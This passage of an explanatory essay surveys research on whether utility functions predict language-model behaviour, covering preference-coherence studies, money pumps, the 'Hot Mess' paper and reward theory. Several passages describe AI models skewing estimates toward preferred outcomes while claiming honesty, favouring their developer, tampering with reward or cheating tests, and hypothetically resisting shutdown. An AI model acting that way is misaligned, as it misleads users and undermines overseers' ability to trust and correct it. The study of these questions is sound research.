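The average monotonicity score is 59.5%, but when Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to choose between two tiers of the same ladder, the models picked the higher tier 97.3% of the time. They nearly always chose the better kayak over the basic one, but were sometimes less likely to choose the better kayak over coffee than the basic kayak over coffee. If the win rate against coffee is above 50% for the basic kayak and below 50% for the better one, the preferences form a cycle.

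Five of the six models tested with and without reasoning scored higher with it, and the three versions of GPT-5.4 gained the most. The largest GPT-5.4 scored lower than the mini version whether reasoning was on or off. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that more capable models are more coherent, though they note that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which complicates comparisons by size.

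The scores are hard to interpret because a flat curve counts as monotone. A model that always chooses the ladder's outcome over a particular statement, however weak the version, passes the test without responding to the tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the table, but its curves were notably flat and showed a significant trend least often. In all six models tested with and without reasoning, significant trends were less common with reasoning. Some of reasoning's apparent benefit may therefore come from models making the same choice regardless of the tier.

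The test is also very strict about small dips. If a chooser's true win rates rose from 20% to 80% in steps of 10 points, 20 independent trials at each tier would usually produce at least one dip by chance. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by using a setting that makes answers nearly repeatable. The base model's 10.1% may still be partly due to small dips, because for this model they used exact probabilities, which almost never tie.

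Their held-out test is less strict. For each ladder, they used 80% of the combinations of tier and outside statement to fit a formula that predicts the model's choices from those two variables, then tested it on the rest. They scored it by the AUC, the chance that the formula gives a higher probability to a case where the model chose the ladder's outcome than to one where it did not. The AUC averaged 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the tier labels. Tier significantly improved predictions in about 95% of ladders, so the models did respond to the strength of the feature, even though their choices often did not follow the exact order.

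Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning on, they averaged 89% for outcomes about life and species but 39% for outcomes about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. But these averages come from only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

### Asking for a price in two ways

Some software asks a language model what a user would pay for things, builds a utility function from the answers, and then chooses on the user's behalf. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such answers are consistent with each other. The model estimates the user's utilities from a short description, and these need not match any preferences of its own.

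Suppose one flight costs $300 and another costs $360. The model is asked about each flight separately and answers that the user would pay at most $350 for the first and $450 for the second. The user would gain $50 from the first flight and $90 from the second, so the user would be indifferent between them if the second cost $40 more. The researchers also ask the model directly how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent. If it answers "up by $15", no single set of dollar values fits all three answers. If it answers "down by $20", the direct answer implies that the user prefers the first flight, while the separate answers imply that the user prefers the second.

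Ford and colleagues asked six models questions of both kinds about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, 15 times each. They assumed only that an offer is worth the value of the item minus its price, and let each item have any value. They then found the values that best reproduced the average answers. Each model gave nine sets of answers, one for each of three user descriptions in each of the three domains. In all nine sets for five models, and in four of the nine for the sixth, they could reject the hypothesis that a single utility function accounted for the answers.

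For flights and apartments, the typical error of the best-fitting values was only 1.6% to 6.1% of the price, which might be good enough for many purposes. For hotels it was 18.9% to 44.9%. This difference doesn't show that the models are worse at judging hotels, because the utility function had more free values to adjust for flights and could fit inconsistent answers much more easily. On average, each set of flight answers contained 38 averages to fit with up to 19 free values, while each set of hotel answers contained 23 averages to fit with only three.

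When Ford and colleagues compared the two methods on the same pair of offers, the answers differed significantly in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. The methods clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 12.5% of cases. Lichtenstein and Slovic found similar reversals between people's choices of bets and the prices they put on them. But Ford and colleagues did not put their questions to people, so their results cannot show whether the models are less consistent than people.

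### Choosing a task and then doing it

In these studies, a model's answers had no consequences for it. By contrast, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then begin work on the one they had chosen. Some choices were between questions to answer, most of them from Quora. Others were between pieces of professional work from GDPval, OpenAI's set of realistic tasks in 44 occupations. A third group offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task.

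Preferences were often strong and similar across models. The models tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, and they chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. Nearly all of them preferred "leisure" questions to any other kind. Wang and colleagues created these by letting models write freely, then having a language model devise questions that would elicit similar writing. What models write without a set task therefore helps predict which questions they choose, which is a modest example of transfer. But a language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others, and the models generally preferred well-written questions, so the wording may explain part of the result.

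Wang and colleagues measured incoherence by the probability that a model's choices among three random questions form a cycle. More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of this probability. However, some of the weaker models strongly favoured either the first option or the second. Excluding the models with the strongest position bias left 14, among which the correlation was −0.60 and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For the professional tasks, the same exclusion left 13 models and a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

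Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a model whose choices depend on the order of the options is incoherent whatever the cause. That is a reasonable way to judge coherence, but position bias is one of the easier problems to deal with when predicting choices, because an observer who has measured it can allow for it.

Two differences in design help to explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Ajayi and colleagues. Ajayi and colleagues averaged over both orders of each pair, which cancels much of the position bias that contributed to the cycles in weaker models. They also based their conclusions about size mainly on three versions of GPT-5.4, whereas Wang and colleagues compared models from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Coherence could rise across that wider range and still vary irregularly among models released together.

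The two tests also differ in difficulty. Two questions picked at random from a ranking of 200 are about 67 places apart on average, so even a noisy chooser will usually order them correctly. Neighbouring tiers of a ladder are meant to be close, which makes them harder to order, and a monotone curve needs six correct steps in a row. If mistakes were independent, a score of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of the steps were correct, since 0.92⁶ is roughly 0.6. That is not far from Zhou and Ackerman's held-out accuracy of 94.4%. A utility function can therefore predict most single choices while failing to reproduce many longer patterns. Ford and colleagues' test is even harder, because a model that ranked every offer consistently would fail it if the dollar amounts did not add up.

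### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model would write better for a prize it preferred. The seven models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Two versions of the prompt differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other.

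Three other language models, which were not shown the promised outcomes, then judged which of the two pieces was better. They compared each pair in both orders and could declare a tie, and the majority decided. The researchers used the same method to compare other pairs of prompts.

| Prompt compared | Alternative | Share of untied comparisons won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
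| Preferred outcome | Standard prompt (funding for a children's hospital) | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Standard prompt plus an instruction to make every effort | Standard prompt | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Standard prompt plus "world-class" writer | Standard prompt plus "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering preferred outcomes did not reliably improve performance in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the effort instruction did in 25. A larger gap between the two utilities did not reliably help either. The result was the same when the models could reason before writing essays, and when the outcomes offered were as large as saving 1,000 lives. The fitted utilities therefore failed to predict effort, even though they predicted about 94% of held-out choices.

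Equal quality would be consistent with expected utility theory if writing well had no downside for the model. A maximiser would then do its best for any outcome it prefers to losing, whether the prize is saving a thousand people or one jellyfish. But the models wrote better when told to try harder, so they had not been doing their best. A maximiser that holds back must have some reason to, such as a preference for less effort, and should then hold back less when the prize is better.

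The models could still have the preferences but doubt that the sponsor existed. They might also have ignored the prize because of other parts of the prompt, such as the essay prompt's instruction to focus solely on the topic. Models wrote worse when the promised outcome was harmful, so they did not ignore promised outcomes altogether. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. The worse writing may therefore be a trained reaction to that kind of text, in which case it would be weak evidence about utilities in general.

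Only 3,865 of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and dispreferred outcomes produced a winner, and the interval does not rule out a small effect. The judges were fairly small models, and the researchers did not test the most capable models available because of the cost. They conclude that these preferences do not act as incentives. The evidence supports this for the quality of short pieces of writing, and further checks on mathematics, coding and other tasks also found no reliable effect. The evidence does not cover cases where a model can bring about the preferred outcome directly.

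### Predicting play in social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each person does better by being selfish, but everyone does better if all cooperate. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) examines whether standard tests of preferences predict how models play in such dilemmas. The three models tested were Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, all open-weight and with about 30 billion parameters each.

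In all three games, a model played one to five rounds with a scripted partner. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, the number was how many tokens to contribute to a shared project. In the collective-risk dilemma, it was how many to contribute to help prevent a loss that might occur if the total was too low. In the common-pool game, it was how heavily to exploit a shared resource that could collapse. The choices also helped or harmed the environment, and the researchers reported these effects separately from the money.

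Their preference-behaviour model has two parts. The first is a utility function, which apart from a scaling factor is

U = θₘ × [(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ × |X − Y| + θᵥ × E.

X is the model's final earnings, Y is its partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The weight θₘ measures how much money matters, and θₐ measures how much of that weight goes to the partner's money. A positive θₑ represents a dislike of inequality, and a negative θₑ represents a liking for it. The weight θᵥ measures concern for the environment.

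Suppose each token contributed to the public good returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the partner, so that contributing one token costs the player a net 0.6. A player who cares only about money, and not about inequality or the environment, should contribute if 0.8θₐ > 0.6(1 − θₐ), which requires θₐ to be above about 0.43.

But a low contribution may also come from poor planning. If the partner copies the player's previous move, contributing now brings a return in the next round, and a player that looks only one round ahead will miss it. The second part of the preference-behaviour model allows for such mistakes. It supposes that the player evaluates the whole remaining game with probability 1 − ω and only the current round with probability ω. It then chooses action a with a probability proportional to

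exp(βq(a) + bR(a)),

where q(a) is the value of the action as the player evaluates it and β is again a measure of reliability. R(a) is 1 if the action repeats the previous one and 0 otherwise, so b measures a tendency to repeat. Two further parameters measure how heavily the player discounts later rounds and how often it chooses completely at random.

Abels and colleagues estimated all these parameters together. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes, and the preference-behaviour model avoids this problem by allowing only a few kinds of mistake. If a language model makes other kinds, they may distort the fitted preferences. Still, a model that allowed for imperfect decisions predicted held-out choices better than one that assumed perfect planning.

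Abels and colleagues varied the language models' preferences by giving them 24 personas, which were instructions to care about particular things, such as their own earnings, equality or the environment. Each model played the games under each persona and also took 15 preference tests, ten of them adapted from established ones. In most of the tests, the model had to decide how to divide money or how much to give up for an environmental cause.

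Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but preference-behaviour models fitted in one game did help predict play in the others. The estimates broadly matched the priorities described in the personas, but the exact weights varied between language models and between games.

The games resemble each other much more than they resemble the tests. In every game, the model chooses a number from 0 to 10 over several rounds with a partner whose strategy the prompt discloses. The tests are single decisions, so they don't show how far ahead a model plans or whether it tends to repeat itself. What carries over between games may therefore include a way of playing as well as preferences. In the human studies, too, predictions carried over better between similar lottery tasks than between different tests of risk attitude.

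### Preferences that affect answers

Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging evidence of transfer in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* The models' donation advice and refusals were consistent with their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The null results on performance agree with Zhou and Ackerman's.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) showed that models' preferences can affect their answers even when the user asks for something neutral. In one experiment, they had models estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate number but mentioned a bet with a friend, under which a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In half the prompts, the causes were swapped.

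The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet should have triggered the good donation half the time. The most biased models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so about 90% of the time. GPT-5.6, the least biased of the leading models, did so 58% of the time. In one example, an answer below 40 million would trigger the good donation. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly writing that its estimate was honest.

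Anyone who knew that these models preferred good causes to bad ones could have predicted the direction of the bias. The contrast with Zhou and Ackerman's result probably depends on how much control the model has. In the writing competition, the model could only improve its chance of winning a prize that the prompt had already fixed. In the bet, its estimate determined which of two outcomes would happen, so the estimate was also a forced choice between them, much like the questions researchers use to elicit utilities.

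Betley and colleagues mostly inferred the models' values from the same behaviour that the values were supposed to explain, which makes some of their results weak evidence for transfer. For instance, they asked models how likely the AI boom was to collapse, in prompts where the user mentioned possibly investing in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Assuming that models favour their developers would therefore have led to the right prediction for only one of the three families. As Betley and colleagues point out, a model whose answers show no bias may have no preference between the companies, or may have one and keep it out of its answers.

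Another of their experiments did measure preferences separately, by asking models how much they liked various human leisure activities. In a new conversation, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had rated higher, even when they had access to a clock they could have used to choose randomly. Stated preferences thus predicted behaviour in a task where they should have had no influence, although the model was again choosing between two options.

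In a smaller, exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. These models could produce the outcome they preferred themselves by completing the transfer, unlike the writers in Zhou and Ackerman's competition.

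## Would more capable systems come to fit the theory?

Utility functions fitted to language models predict some of their behaviour and miss the rest. According to a well-known argument, this is temporary, because inconsistent systems lose things they value and highly capable systems will not let that happen. Stephen Omohundro sketched the argument in 2007 and 2008, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets it out roughly as follows:

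1. An agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory is exploitable. Someone could offer it a series of trades, each of which it would accept, that leaves it with a certain loss.
2. Highly capable AI systems will not be exploitable.
3. So they will obey the axioms and act as if they were maximising expected utility.
4. Knowing this will help us predict what they do.

Bales rejects the first, second and fourth claims as they stand, but thinks that weaker versions of them may be true.

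### A money pump

Suppose an agent prefers olives to ham on its pizza, mushrooms to olives, and ham to mushrooms. It will pay a penny to swap its pizza for one it prefers. It starts with a ham pizza and $10.

| Offer | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ham and 1 cent | olives | $9.99 |
| Second | olives and 1 cent | mushrooms | $9.98 |
| Third | mushrooms and 1 cent | ham | $9.97 |

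Every swap gives the agent a topping it prefers, but after three swaps it has the pizza it started with and three cents less. If someone repeats the offers, it will accept them again, and after 100 rounds it will have paid $3. This is called a money pump, and it could also have been used on the student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. An agent that gave each topping a fixed number, and paid only to move to a higher number, would never pay to return to ham.

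This simple pump fails if the agent looks ahead. Suppose it knows that these three offers are coming and that they will stop as soon as it refuses one. It can work out that if it swaps olives for mushroom at the second offer, it will swap mushroom for ham at the third. Because it prefers olives to ham, it accepts the first offer and refuses the second. It has paid one cent for a pizza it likes better than the original, so it is no worse off, even though its preferences still form a cycle. In his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson constructs more elaborate sequences designed to exploit agents that know every offer in advance.

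### Do the theorems show that violators lose?

The argument depends on all four axioms, not just transitivity. Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none.

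In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no such theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem show that preferences obeying certain axioms can be represented by a utility function, but neither is about losses. Dutch book theorems show that a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone whose degrees of belief violate the rules of probability, but these theorems place no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

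Money pumps could fill this gap, but they depend on assumptions about how an agent chooses. Thornley mainly criticises the money pump for completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. In his example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

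Suppose she owns the egg and a dollar. A dealer offers her the album for both. She has no preference either way, so she may accept. The dealer then offers her the egg alone for the album. She may accept again, and if she does, she has the egg back but has lost a dollar.

She can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg with the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she has no preference between the album and the egg alone.

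Thornley shows that the rule never forces her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Under these conditions, she gives up an option A only if doing so leads to at least one option that is not worse than A. Suppose giving up A leads to B and C, and the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. If she preferred B to C, then by transitivity C would also be worse than A, and she would not have given A up. So she cannot prefer the forbidden B to C.

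Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume complete preferences, so they do not show that an agent with preferential gaps must obey those axioms either. The best reply to Thornley is that an agent that doesn't know what is coming may give up A and find that everything left is worse. Thornley would blame this loss on the agent's ignorance, not its preferences. That may be enough to defend the agent's rationality, but real AI systems will rarely know every offer in advance, so they may still gain from completing their preferences.

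Bales suspects that the pump for completeness works for his purposes, because he wants to model what a system does, not how it decides. In the dealer's sequence, the woman behaves exactly like someone who likes the album best. But if she were offered a choice between only the album and the egg, without having turned anything down, she might take the egg. A ranking of the items alone can't reproduce both choices. So an agent can be safe from this pump and still be unpredictable to an observer who doesn't know what it has already refused.

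Bales finds a different gap in the first premise. Nobody has produced a money pump for continuity, the axiom that no outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it would spoil any gamble. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a disaster whether its chance was 10%, 1% or one in a billion. This may be foolish, but the payment is not a certain loss, because it buys a little safety. An AI system that treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might behave this way. Bales suggests that we could assume continuity to keep the model simple, as long as we remember that it is an assumption.

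### Would capable systems avoid exploitation?

The case for the second premise is that developers work very hard to make systems competent, keep those that perform best and increasingly use AI to improve them. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, this process should remove them. Bales accepts that it will remove some, but doubts that removing them all would be worthwhile.

He points out that companies face fierce competition, yet their boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then has cyclical preferences, like the pizza agent, even if each member's ranking is consistent. Companies continue to vote, presumably because few people exploit such cycles or because voting has other advantages.

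To exploit an inconsistency in an agent's preferences, someone has to know about it, want to take advantage of it, and have the things the agent would trade for. A person in that position can usually exploit the agent in other ways. Fraudsters use false information, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. Obeying the axioms doesn't protect an AI system against either method.

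Consistency also has drawbacks. Developers could put the same effort into making a system better at finance, for example, which might protect it from more losses. Exact maximisation takes an impossible amount of computation when a system distinguishes many states of the world, although approximations may be feasible. And a system with cyclical preferences has a reason not to give its successor consistent ones. Suppose the pizza agent designs a successor that ranks mushrooms first, olives second and ham third. The successor will pay to replace ham with mushrooms, even though the pizza agent prefers ham to mushrooms.

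However, an agent can lose money without anyone trying to exploit it. Katja Grace of AI Impacts imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for evening access alone, although an ordinary membership costs $5. Bales acknowledges that such losses can happen, but thinks they justify protection only against sequences of choices likely to arise naturally.

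He therefore replaces the second premise with the weaker claim that competition and training will push AI systems towards expected utility maximisation, most strongly in situations they meet often or in which exploitation is a serious risk. If he is right, the theory would best describe a system in situations where developers had already trained and tested it. It would help little in unfamiliar situations, where people most need predictions, because the pressure would be weakest there.

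### A pressure towards coherence

Grace defends a different version of the argument. Shah had objected that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, so coherence rules nothing out. Grace accepts this logical point but replies that coherence arguments can still make some behaviours more likely.

She mainly argues that a system's behaviour may look consistent even when the preferences that produce it conflict. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and they will probably drive off once they settle the argument. Similarly, a system with conflicting preferences may change when it notices the conflict, when its makers correct the conflict, or when more consistent systems outcompete it.

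Grace also expects these changes to make systems more goal-directed. Suppose an agent is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one. It is more likely to settle on a rate of about 12 than to start wanting the exact sequence of trades it has been making. It will then waste less and pursue red and blue balls more effectively. Strange goals that fit the old behaviour perfectly are possible, but few ways of reforming the agent would lead to them.

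This is a good answer to Shah's objection, but it departs from the as-if reading because it requires real preferences inside the system. Grace admits that her argument doesn't obviously apply to a system that has none, and that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years, although she notes that AI might change much faster.

Even a strong pressure towards coherence might not tell an observer where a system will end up. The pizza agent can remove its cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences:

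- If it comes to prefer mushrooms to ham, its favourite is mushrooms.
- If it comes to prefer olives to mushrooms, its favourite is olives.
- If it comes to prefer ham to olives, its favourite is ham.

All three results are equally consistent, and each changes only one preference. An observer could predict that the agent will stop paying to trade in a circle, but not which pizza it will order. Grace's ball example is easier to predict because the agent's price will settle within a range that is already narrow.

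Expected utility maximisation may not be the only stable result either. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern), an essay on what minds might develop into, gives the example of an economy. People who care greatly about a possible flood spend money preparing for it, which leaves them with less influence if the flood doesn't come. Adding a chance of a flood therefore changes what the economy pursues in dry years, which violates independence. Yet economies can become more effective over time. The essay presents the example as tentative because its author knows of no mathematical account of how an economy could protect itself against invaders or thieves.

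One commenter replied that, other things being equal, an agent that cares only about the distant future will affect it more than one that also cares about, say, behaving well. This is true almost by definition, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the coherence argument needs. An agent that cares about keeping its promises can also have consistent preferences, so competition would favour the agent that cares only about the distant future because of what it wants, not because it is more consistent.

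### Coherent about what?

Even if the first three steps are correct and a future system acts exactly as expected utility theory requires, we can predict its behaviour only if we know its utility function, the outcomes to which the function applies and the system's probabilities. Bales rejects the fourth step for this reason. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so knowing only that a system maximises one does not rule out any behaviour.

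Even if the outcomes are restricted to ordinary things, such as coins and walls in a video game, an agent's past behaviour can fit more than one utility function. A perfectly coherent CoinRun agent could have been maximising either coins collected or distance travelled to the right, and its training record would have fitted both. A more coherent agent would have been better at pursuing whichever goal it had, so a wrong guess about the goal could have led to larger prediction errors.

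The best reply is that some predictions don't require an exact utility function. Suppose an AI system wants to win as many chess games as possible, with no limit on when or where. Computing power would help it, and it can't win if someone switches it off. The same holds for many other goals with no natural limit, so an observer who doesn't know which of these goals a system has might still expect it to acquire resources and resist being switched off.

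But this prediction rests mostly on the assumption that the goal is unlimited. A chess program whose utility depends only on the result of the current game, and which can only submit legal moves, would have no use for more computers. We need evidence about a real system's training, goals and abilities to decide which description applies to it. Bales suggests studying current training methods, or arguing that successful systems will tend to have simple goals, but simplicity alone does not show whether a system has a goal or follows a rule. He also wonders whether such knowledge would be more useful than the formal theory. He prefers to use several models of AI behaviour together, including expected utility theory.

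### Do more capable models make more consistent errors?

Whether present systems are becoming more coherent is partly an empirical question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things on each attempt. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into two parts:

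error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ from that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and it approaches 1 when nearly all the error comes from variation between attempts.

The measure is easy to calculate in their coding experiment. A model tries to fix a software fault, and automatic tests check the result. Each pass scores 1 and each failure scores 0. If the model passes a test in a share p of its attempts, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p).

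| Passes in 30 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

For a single test, error-incoherence therefore equals the pass rate, as long as the model fails at least once. If a model always failed a test and now passes it nine times in ten, its error-incoherence has risen from 0 to 0.9, although it may be trying to do the same thing as before. Across many tests, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error, so tests that the model fails more often count for more.

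Besides coding, the tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a logarithmic measure of the distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

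The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer. It also rose with the number of actions the models took in coding tasks. Harder questions often lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in both.

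Deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced error-incoherence more, because averaging E answers divides the variance by about E and leaves the bias unchanged. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average over several attempts.

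Results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, and the rise was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The paper also surveyed 15 people, and the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by another group. Hägele and colleagues summarise the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

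The "Hot Mess" paper nevertheless suggests that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. One reason it gives is that a language model is a dynamical system (each step of its output depends on the state left by earlier steps), and almost no dynamical systems act as optimisers of a fixed goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the LessWrong writer RobertM replies that almost no dynamical systems produce grammatical English either. Developers train models to write it, and they also work hard to train models that can pursue long tasks.

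RobertM also objects to the measure itself. A model with very little bias and slightly more variance would have high error-incoherence even if it almost never failed, while a rock, which does the same thing every time, would count as perfectly coherent. Bias can also come from lack of ability. The smallest networks in the imitation experiment missed the target because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming at something else. In Gemma 3, another family of models, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger in four of five groups of questions. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

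The finding on length has critics too. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the difference between longer and shorter attempts may reflect the questions more than the models. A short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a longer chain could support any of them, so longer attempts would vary more whichever model made them. Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

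For expected utility theory, the most important limitation is that variance does not measure violations of the axioms. The pizza agent accepts the same three losing trades every time, so its behaviour has no variance, but its preferences form a cycle. An agent that is indifferent between two routes and picks one at random varies from one attempt to the next without violating any axiom. Wang and colleagues' finding that more capable models' choices form fewer cycles bears more directly on the coherence argument, though position bias in weaker models accounts for part of that trend.

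Variance limits prediction whatever its cause. If a model passes a test in half of its attempts, nobody using only the task and the model's past record can predict the result of a single attempt better than a coin toss. A correct utility function would not help, because the model has the same goal when it passes as when it fails.

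## Other ways to predict what a trained system will do

Developers know things about a trained system that its record of behaviour doesn't show, including what text it learned from and which actions earned rewards. Several accounts of AI behaviour start from this knowledge instead of a fitted utility function. Their predictions are often the same for familiar situations but different for unfamiliar ones, so the unfamiliar ones are the best tests.

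### Rewards as causes of behaviour

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued against the simplest forecast, that a system trained by reinforcement learning will pursue reward. In his view, a reward changes the network so that it is more likely to act the same way in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The network is processing information about rubbish and bins at those moments, so the reward strengthens the computations that lead from seeing rubbish to picking it up, which need not involve the reward. If the robot later learns what the button does, its training so far will not have made it more likely to press the button.

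Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. The robot would be one if it reliably chose to press the button and leave the rubbish on the floor rather than clear the floor without a reward. He expects that reward will not be the main goal of most trained systems. He also argues that a reward function is not a kind of utility function, because it strengthens some behaviours and does not give the system a measure of how good each outcome is.

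One objection is that training keeps whatever scores well, so it should produce systems that want to score well. Turner replies that if a robot earns a reward only by binning rubbish, training favours wanting rubbish in bins just as strongly as wanting reward. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet people want many other things. This reply shows that the objection is inconclusive but doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely.

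Turner later limited his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly and don't plan using a learned model of the world. A system that predicts the reward of each possible future and chooses the one with the highest is much closer to a reward optimiser. Language models are another difficulty for the argument, because their earlier training text discusses reward, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner has accepted this point and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022.

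He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning alone will not produce a reward optimiser. He would consider this prediction wrong if a system that nobody had told to pursue reward tampered with its reward signal and chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings. Cheating on a test would not be enough, because a coding model that writes the expected answers into its program may be pursuing reward or may only have learned a habit that makes tests pass.

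### Shards and the maze network

Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into shard theory. A shard is a disposition that past rewards have strengthened and particular situations trigger. A baby who has enjoyed juice may reach for a juice bottle when she sees one but otherwise take no interest in juice. Several shards can be active at once and favour different actions. To predict behaviour in a new situation, we would therefore ask which of the situation's features resemble those present when the system earned rewards.

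Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, examined this idea in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using a small network from Langosco and colleagues' cheese experiment. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top right corner. Turner had informally predicted that the network would sometimes go to the cheese and sometimes to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, and it did.

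The researchers then tried to predict whether it would go to the cheese or the corner in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two separated at some square. They used three measurements: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese, and the number of steps from that square to the cheese. Their predictions were correct in 82.4% of the mazes they hadn't used to fit the model. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so using the measurements removed a little over a third of the errors. The researchers had picked these three from a longer list because their effects were the most consistent, so the 82.4% may be slightly too high.

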